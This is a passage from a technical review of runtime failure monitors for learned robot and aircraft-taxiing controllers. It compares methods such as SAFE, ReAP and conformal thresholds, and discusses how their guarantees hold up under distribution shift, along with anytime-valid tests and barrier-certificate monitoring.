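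The most direct way to predict failure is to include failures in the training data. *SAFE* (2025) does this for policies that accept written instructions. It argues that treating every unseen scenario as a failure is too restrictive for such policies, because people will constantly give them new tasks. The paper finds that when a policy is failing, its internal signals tend to move into the same region, even across different tasks. A small classifier can therefore learn from failures in some tasks and check for the same pattern in others.

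In simulation, SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 81 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on and 78 percent on new ones. The drop is small, so the pattern seems to carry over to new tasks, where the best alternative reached 74 percent. However, the real-robot tests used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, or 780 runs in all. To collect the failed runs, a designer has to wait for the robot to fail or make it fail.

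SAFE judges the run so far. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, also from October 2026, add a prediction of what the next movements will do. A scene may look normal just before a movement that will knock something over. ReAP works as follows:

1. A detector learns to estimate risk from camera images. The target is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run, it rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began.
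2. The detector also compresses each image into a short list of numbers that captures signs of failure.
3. A second network takes the detector's representation and the movements the policy proposes, and predicts what the list will be after them.
4. The detector estimates the risk of this predicted future. The robot gets an alarm if either the present or the future risk exceeds its threshold, which comes from successful runs.

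ReAP is similar to a latent safety filter, but it predicts only one block of movements ahead and has no fallback policy. Its predictor uses the proposed movements. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent.

Another monitor, *RoboMonitor* (2026), is meant to need fewer labels. It caught 11 of 12 failures in 40 simulated runs of a sorting task, and 15 of 18 in 40 real runs of a packing task. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries. At least 50 of the 80 runs contained no failure, so by the rule of three, the true rate of unnecessary recoveries could be as high as about 6 percent.

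### Accuracy, data and warning time

Liu and colleagues compared both approaches in four combinations of robot policy and simulated tasks. Averaging their figures for each monitor gives the following results. Missed failures count as alarms at the very end of the run:

| Monitor | Trained on failed runs | Balanced accuracy (%) | Average first alarm in failed runs (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (three combinations) | no | 55 | 28 |
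| logpZO | no | 68 | 65 |
| FIPER | no | 77 | 60 |
| SAFE, simpler version | yes | 70 | 59 |
| ReAP | yes | 80 | 40 |

ReAP had the best average accuracy, and its alarms came much earlier than those of the other accurate monitors. STAC's alarms came earliest, but its accuracy was barely better than chance. FIPER was more accurate than SAFE even though it trained on no failures, so the choice of signal matters at least as much as whether the training data include failures. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71, 90 and 80 percent, and FIPER's was 51, 76 and 80 percent. This comparison comes from ReAP's developers, and for the real tasks they trained ReAP on failures from the same tasks it monitored.

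Success-only monitors are much easier to set up. Römer and colleagues used 10 successful runs for each real task and 50 for each simulated one. When failures do little harm, as when a robot arm drops a towel, collecting a few dozen is probably worth the effort. For an aircraft, a designer might train on successes and save any recorded failures for calibration. Agia notes that a guarantee on catching failures requires failed runs, though the class-conditional calibration described earlier needs only 19 for a 5 percent miss rate.

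Neither approach has shown reliably low false alarm rates in new environments. FAIL-Detect's thresholds failed with the crumpled towel. STAC worked well with unfamiliar boxes but poorly with other policies. With thresholds set on familiar tasks, SAFE matched or beat the best alternatives on new tasks in simulation. However, that comparison uses balanced accuracy, which doesn't show the false alarm rate separately.

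The warning times are also hard to apply to safety. An alarm 40 percent of the way through a 30-second run comes at 12 seconds, which is too late if the arm hits someone at 8 seconds. An alarm is early enough only if the time between it and the harm is at least as long as the fallback needs, and the table gives neither of these times.

### When the task succeeds but something goes wrong

These monitors mostly learn from whether the robot completed its task, which can differ from whether it stayed safe. A robot can fail to finish folding a towel without endangering anyone, or succeed in delivering a block after brushing against a person's hand. If successful runs in the calibration data include such contact, a success-only monitor will learn to accept it, and a classifier trained on task outcomes will learn to associate it with success.

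Agia's division of failures into erratic movement and lack of progress helps somewhat, because erratic movement is more likely to be dangerous and can trigger a faster response. But neither category covers a smooth, steady movement towards someone's hand.

A designer could instead label each run by whether anything unsafe happened, and train SAFE or ReAP on those labels. For FAIL-Detect or FIPER, the designer could remove runs with unsafe contact from the training and calibration data. Both approaches require somebody to define unsafe contact and check the recordings for it. For a taxiing aircraft, they would have to decide whether a run counts as unsafe if the aircraft rolled briefly onto the grass, returned to the runway and reached the far end on time.

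## What guarantees survive a change of environment

Every monitor described so far gets its training data or its threshold from already sampled environments. Good results in those environments guarantee nothing about a new one unless some assumption connects the two.

### Two worlds with the same samples

Suppose TaxiNet mistakes yellow lines for the centreline and steers towards them. Imagine two worlds that are identical on every runway the designer has sampled, including every image and label. Both worlds contain a new runway where fresh snow hides everything except one yellow line, so the camera records the same image in both. In one world the line marks the edge of the runway and the aircraft follows it onto the grass, but in the other it marks the middle and the aircraft taxis safely.

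The argument has three premises:

1. The worlds agree on all the sampled data, so the designer builds the same monitor in both.
2. The monitor's answer depends only on how the designer built it and on the images it receives.
3. The new image leads to failure in one world but not in the other.

The monitor therefore produces the same output in both worlds, and that output is wrong in one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help. If the monitor raises the alarm with probability p, it misses the failure with probability 1 − p where the line marks the edge, and raises a false alarm with probability p where the line marks the middle. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

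More data from the sampled runways can't help either, because it would be the same in both worlds. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar image would catch the failure, but it would also stop the aircraft on the harmless runway. The designer could distinguish the two worlds with GPS and a map of the runway, or with labels from the new runway. Without such information, the designer has to assume that one of the worlds doesn't occur, for instance because no airport marks an edge in yellow.

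Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no one can work out a classifier's accuracy in a new environment without assuming something about the change, even if they know the full distributions of the labelled training data and of the new images. They also show that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change.

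Take an invented monitor that flags dark images. In the designer's data, 20 percent of images are unsafe. Of the unsafe images 80 percent are dark, compared with 20 percent of the safe ones. About 5.9 percent of the bright images, which the monitor passes, are therefore unsafe. In a new place, the share of dark images rises from 32 to 50 percent. There are two simple explanations:

- **Covariate shift.** Darkness has become more common, but a dark image is as likely to be unsafe as before. Of the images the monitor passes, 5.9 percent are still unsafe.
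- **Label shift.** Danger has become more common, but unsafe images look the way they did. Half of all images are now unsafe, including 20 percent of those the monitor passes.

The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so they can't show which figure is right.

Label shift does not change recall. The invented monitor catches 80 percent of unsafe images however common they are, because its recall depends only on what unsafe images look like. The TaxiNet monitor's threshold is set using only unsafe images, so its recall guarantee would also hold if failures became more frequent but did not otherwise change.

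### Assumptions that connect old environments to new ones

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) describe an assumption as a condition that, if true of the real robot and its surroundings, extends a guarantee from a model and its data to the robot. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Assumptions about sensing and perception were often vague, and those about neural networks were rarely stated.

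The guarantees for vision-based controllers rest mainly on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What the designer needs | What then holds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | calibration data that resemble the new place | miss rate of α on average | the new runway has unfamiliar markings |
| Bounded shift | a limit t on how far the unsafe images have moved | miss rate of at most α + t | nobody knows t |
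| Known parameter ranges | every parameter that matters, with its range | safety across the range, if the analysis covers it | paint or puddles are not on the list |
| Covariate shift only | unlabelled images from the new place | miss rate of α after reweighting | the same line marks an edge here and the middle there |
| Labels from the new place | enough unsafe images from there | miss rate of α there | the place changes again |

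Tubes and perception contracts rely on known parameter ranges, while most of the monitors with conformal thresholds rely on exchangeability. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector this way, lists changing surroundings, different operators, hardware wear and sensor drift among the things that break exchangeability on a working robot.

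A designer can make exchangeability more plausible by treating each airport, instead of each image, as one sample. Suppose the designer picks five airports at random, finds the threshold that gives the desired recall at each, and uses the most cautious of the five. A sixth random airport has at most a one in six chance of needing a more cautious threshold, so the monitor has at least an 83 percent chance of reaching the desired recall there. Raising this to 95 percent takes 19 airports. The guarantee covers airports with unfamiliar paint, provided they come from the same population as the sampled ones.

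### How far the miss rate can rise

The total variation distance t between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Once the designer has fixed the threshold, "the monitor misses this image" is an event like any other. If the distribution of unsafe images moves by t, the probability of a miss can therefore rise by at most t:

miss rate in the new environment ≤ α + t

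*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for conformal guarantees in general. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more detailed version in which each calibration example can have its own distance from the new example.

For example, suppose the designer calibrates a monitor to miss 0.5 percent of unsafe images. At a new airport, yellow lines cause 3 percent of the unsafe images, the monitor misses all of these, and the other 97 percent look as they did before. Then t is 3 percent, and the miss rate is 0.97 × 0.5 + 3, or about 3.5 percent. This is about seven times the target and almost equal to the bound.

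If the designer knew that t was at most 3 percent, calibrating for a miss rate of 2 percent would guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent at the new airport. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a similar correction, which enlarges the safety margin to cover every distribution within a set distance of the calibration data. Such a correction can't guarantee a miss rate below t unless the monitor flags everything.

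The bound is useless if t, the total variation distance, compares whole images, because every image from a new runway differs in some pixel from every old one, which makes the distance 1. The threshold depends only on the classifier's scores, so t can compare their distributions instead, and these may hardly change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores. In one of its examples, the tighter bound still supports 90 percent coverage in large samples when the total variation bound guarantees nothing.

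In the TaxiNet results, the calibrated monitor missed 1.9 percent of unsafe images at Newark in clear weather, instead of 0.5 percent. Ignoring sampling error, the scores of unsafe images must therefore have shifted by at least 1.4 percentage points. Calculating this requires labelled images from Newark. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate total variation distance from samples alone, and proposes other measures that use unlabelled data. By the two-worlds argument, these measures must also rely on some assumption about the labels.

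The monitor can also cause a shift. A stricter threshold triggers the fallback more often, which slows the aircraft and changes the states it visits and the images it records. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with this problem for groups of robots, where updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee that produced them.

### Recalibrating on the new runways

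Chakraborty and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, adding labelled images from the test conditions to the calibration set. Average recall rose from 99.2 to 99.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 89.8 to 87.3 percent. If a quarter of the images were unsafe, this amounts to between 30 and 45 new false alarms for each extra unsafe image caught.

The average also conceals differences between runways:

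| Runway and weather | Recall before → after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KMWH, overcast | 98.3 → 98.5 | 94.8 → 93.5 |
| KEWR, clear | 98.1 → 98.7 | 89.0 → 84.8 |
| KEWR, overcast | 98.8 → 99.3 | 91.1 → 88.6 |
| KSFO, clear | 99.9 → 99.9 | 72.3 → 67.0 |
| KSFO, overcast | 99.9 → 99.9 | 70.1 → 64.8 |

Recall stayed below 99.5 percent in four of the ten combinations of runway and weather. At KSFO it was already above the target, so a threshold calibrated for that runway alone could have been looser and removed false alarms, but accuracy there fell by another five points. The figures suggest that one threshold was used for all the runways, in which case the guarantee holds for the mixture of runways and not for each one. Separate thresholds would probably have been better, since the airport is known when the monitor runs.

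The researchers call the added images "privileged" because a robot in service wouldn't have them. Each image's label records whether TaxiNet would take the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds. An operator could get these labels from a simulator, but only after modeling the new runway and computing its tube, and then the runway would no longer be unknown. The operator also can't collect them by letting the aircraft run until it fails, because guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.5 percent requires at least 199 unsafe images.

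Ordinary operation gives biased labels, because the operator sees how TaxiNet performs only when the monitor raises no alarm. After an alarm, the fallback takes over, and nobody learns whether TaxiNet would have failed. The operator therefore learns about missed failures but almost never about false alarms.

It might be safer to collect images while a person taxis the aircraft along the new runway and an accurate positioning system records its state. Engineers could later run TaxiNet on these images to see what it would have commanded. This would reveal a misleading line without the aircraft having to follow it. However, a careful pilot stays near the centreline, and computing a tube also requires images from near the edges.

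### What each way of updating the threshold needs

Weighted conformal prediction needs no labels from the new environment. It gives each calibration image a weight

w(I) = p_new(I) / p_old(I)

where p_new and p_old are how common such images are in the new and old environments. If half of the calibration images come from night-time and the new airport operates only at night, the night images get a weight of 2 and the day images get zero. The threshold then comes from the weighted scores. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses such weights to check rules about how a system behaves over time.

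*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that weighting the calibration data by the density ratio p_new/p_old works only if the same input carries the same risk in both environments and the designer knows the ratio or can estimate it very accurately. The method also fails when the new environment has a feature missing from the calibration data, because p_old is then zero and no weight can make up for the missing examples.

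Gibbs and Candès's own method assumes nothing about how the environment changes, but it needs the true answer after every prediction. For a monitor, it would adjust the miss rate setting α_k after each unsafe image:

α_{k+1} = α_k + γ(α − err_k)

Here α is the target, err_k is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and γ is the step size. Each miss makes the monitor more cautious, and each catch relaxes it slightly. After N unsafe images, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

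(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Nγ)

With a target and starting value of 5 percent and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is about 191/N, where N is the number of unsafe images. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the average at all for the first 200 or so unsafe images, and it takes about 19,100 to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on stock market volatility, where the true value arrives the next day and a wrong prediction causes no damage. The method's error rate stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold's did not. On a runway, each miss could lead to an accident. If the operator learned only about misses, the method's setting would also fall with each one, and after eleven misses the monitor would flag every image.

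Other methods need less feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) handles cases where the true label becomes visible only if the predicted set contains it. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system never learns whether its predictions were right. In randomly chosen rounds, it obtains the true label instead of making a prediction. The share of these rounds falls in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of rounds, so the system obtains about 100 labels in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million. Average coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate.

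This guarantee assumes that the system's decisions don't affect which inputs come next, but a taxiing aircraft's steering determines its next image. The method might suit a single decision before each run, such as whether to use TaxiNet. Even then, if a human pilot took over, the run wouldn't show whether TaxiNet would have failed.

Human feedback works better when the person's action is itself the label. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a person taught a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard and sometimes corrected it. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot's calibrated uncertainty grew until it asked for help. It didn't ask for help when the person kept to straight strokes.

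### Tests that run at every step

A robot can check whether the assumption behind its threshold still holds, instead of adjusting the threshold. However, repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm and runs 25 times a second, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute is about 78 percent if the checks are independent. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the robot checks.

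Such tests work like a series of bets against the assumption. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may end up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Suppose this should happen at most 10 percent of the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 whenever the surprise happens, and by 0.8 whenever it doesn't. If the assumption is true, the average factor is at most

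0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the score isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α to α. For a 5 percent limit, the alarm level is 20, which three surprises in a row would reach.

If surprises begin to happen half the time, the alarm typically comes about eight steps later. But the score tends to shrink during normal operation, and after 100 normal steps it would be so low that the alarm would take about 32 steps. The delay therefore depends on the size of the bets.

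If nothing has changed, a classifier shouldn't be able to tell which of two camera images is more recent. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) detects changes by testing whether a classifier can. With the false alarm rate limited to 1 percent, the method raised two false alarms in 300 unchanged taxi runs in the X-Plane flight simulator. In another experiment, it detected a changed camera angle in all 100 trials, after 21.8 time steps on average.

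### Testing a learned safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) applies such a test to a safety proof. A barrier certificate is a function B of the robot's state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the robot is unsafe, and isn't expected to rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a robot that starts at x₀ has at most a B(x₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe. The condition that B isn't expected to rise may fail when B is a network trained on samples or when the surroundings change.

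The test statistic M starts at 1 and changes with each observed step:

M_{k+1} = M_k × (1 + λ_k [B(x_{k+1}) − B(x_k)])

The bet λ_k depends only on what the robot has already observed. It never exceeds 1/B(x_k), so M can't become negative. The basic rule raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α.

Always betting the maximum makes M equal to B divided by its starting value. With an alarm level of 20, a run that starts at B = 0.02 then triggers the alarm when B reaches 0.4, but a run that starts at 0.1 has to reach 2. Cao, Wu and colleagues therefore bet more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. For example, if B doubled five times and fell back between doublings, a monitor that bet the maximum on every rise and nothing on every fall would bring M to 32.

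The designer can also make the alarm level vary over a run. For the first two systems below, it started at about 1,090 and fell to 20, which filters out brief disturbances while keeping the 5 percent limit. For the robot arm, it started low so that alarms would come early. This weakens the guarantee, and with the arm's settings the limit on false alarms works out to about 27 percent per run.

| System | What was wrong | Runs with an alarm (%) | Unsafe without stopping (%) | Unsafe when stopped at the alarm (%) |
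|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with a learned controller | certificate invalid from the start | 46.69 | 42.88 | 22.69 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | new disturbance from step 100 | 47.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated robot arm | rotated commands or an outside force | 76.11 | 46.11 | 10.56 |

The fall from 42.88 to 22.69 percent is a real benefit, but the environment didn't change in that test. The certificate was wrong from the beginning because the researchers had trained it on samples. In the test where the environment did change, almost half of the runs raised an alarm. The alarms were correct, since the certificate no longer held, but stopping those runs prevented no failures because no run became unsafe even without the stop.

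The robot arm's results are more encouraging. The stop reduced the number of runs that left the permitted workspace from 83 to 19, out of 180 runs with a fault, and no run without a fault raised an alarm. With the stop, however, the arm completed its task in only 5.56 percent of the faulty runs. Some faults pushed the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger the stop.

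All of these faults affected the robot's movements, not its vision. The test also computes B from the robot's state. An arm can usually calculate its position from its joints, but TaxiNet estimates its position from the camera. If a stripe made that estimate wrong, B could look normal while the aircraft left the runway.

The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. Over 1,000 taxi runs, a 5 percent limit allows about 50 false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 runs below 5 percent would mean dividing the per-run limit by 1,000, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000 and delays every genuine alarm.

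*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that give a range for each probability. The extended test could check whether the learned ranges used by a cautious risk monitor, such as the range for the probability that a waiting truck drives onto the runway, still fit what the robot observes.

### Detecting a change and finding the unsafe inputs

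A change detector would correctly raise the same alarm in both worlds with the yellow line, because the runway is new. But the alarm wouldn't show whether following the line was dangerous, so the robot would have to either treat every image from that runway as unsafe or keep using a monitor whose guarantee no longer held.

Knowing what kind of change has happened helps somewhat, because a faulty camera calls for another sensor, while a new environment may need new labels. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) distinguishes a new environment from a degraded sensor, and tests this on a robot that imitates a docking spacecraft.

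Other tests look for a loss of performance rather than a change in the images. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore harmless changes, and tests whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. This test requires labels after deployment. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does not. However, Zhang, Cai and colleagues object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) that label-free guarantees depend on assumptions about the model that are hard to check.

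Their compromise combines many machine-generated labels with a few true ones:

estimated error = error on many images with generated labels + (true error − error with generated labels) on a few checked images

Suppose a monitor's error rate is 2 percent when measured with generated labels. On 200 images that people have checked, the true rate is 4 percent, but the generated labels give 1 percent, which is 3 points too low. Adding those 3 points to the original 2 percent gives a corrected estimate of 5 percent. The limit on false alarms holds however poor the generated labels are, but poor labels make the test slower to detect a problem.

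The test uses the average error since deployment, which can delay an alarm considerably. If a robot works normally for 90 days and its error rate then jumps by 50 percentage points, the average takes ten days to rise by 5 points, even with perfect labels every day.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that detects harmful changes much sooner. It trains a policy with a guaranteed bound on its average performance in familiar environments, and treats results worse than that bound as evidence of a harmful change. In the paper's examples, a handful of trials was enough. The robot has to perform badly in those trials for the test to work, which is acceptable if it might drop an object but not if it is an aircraft on a runway.
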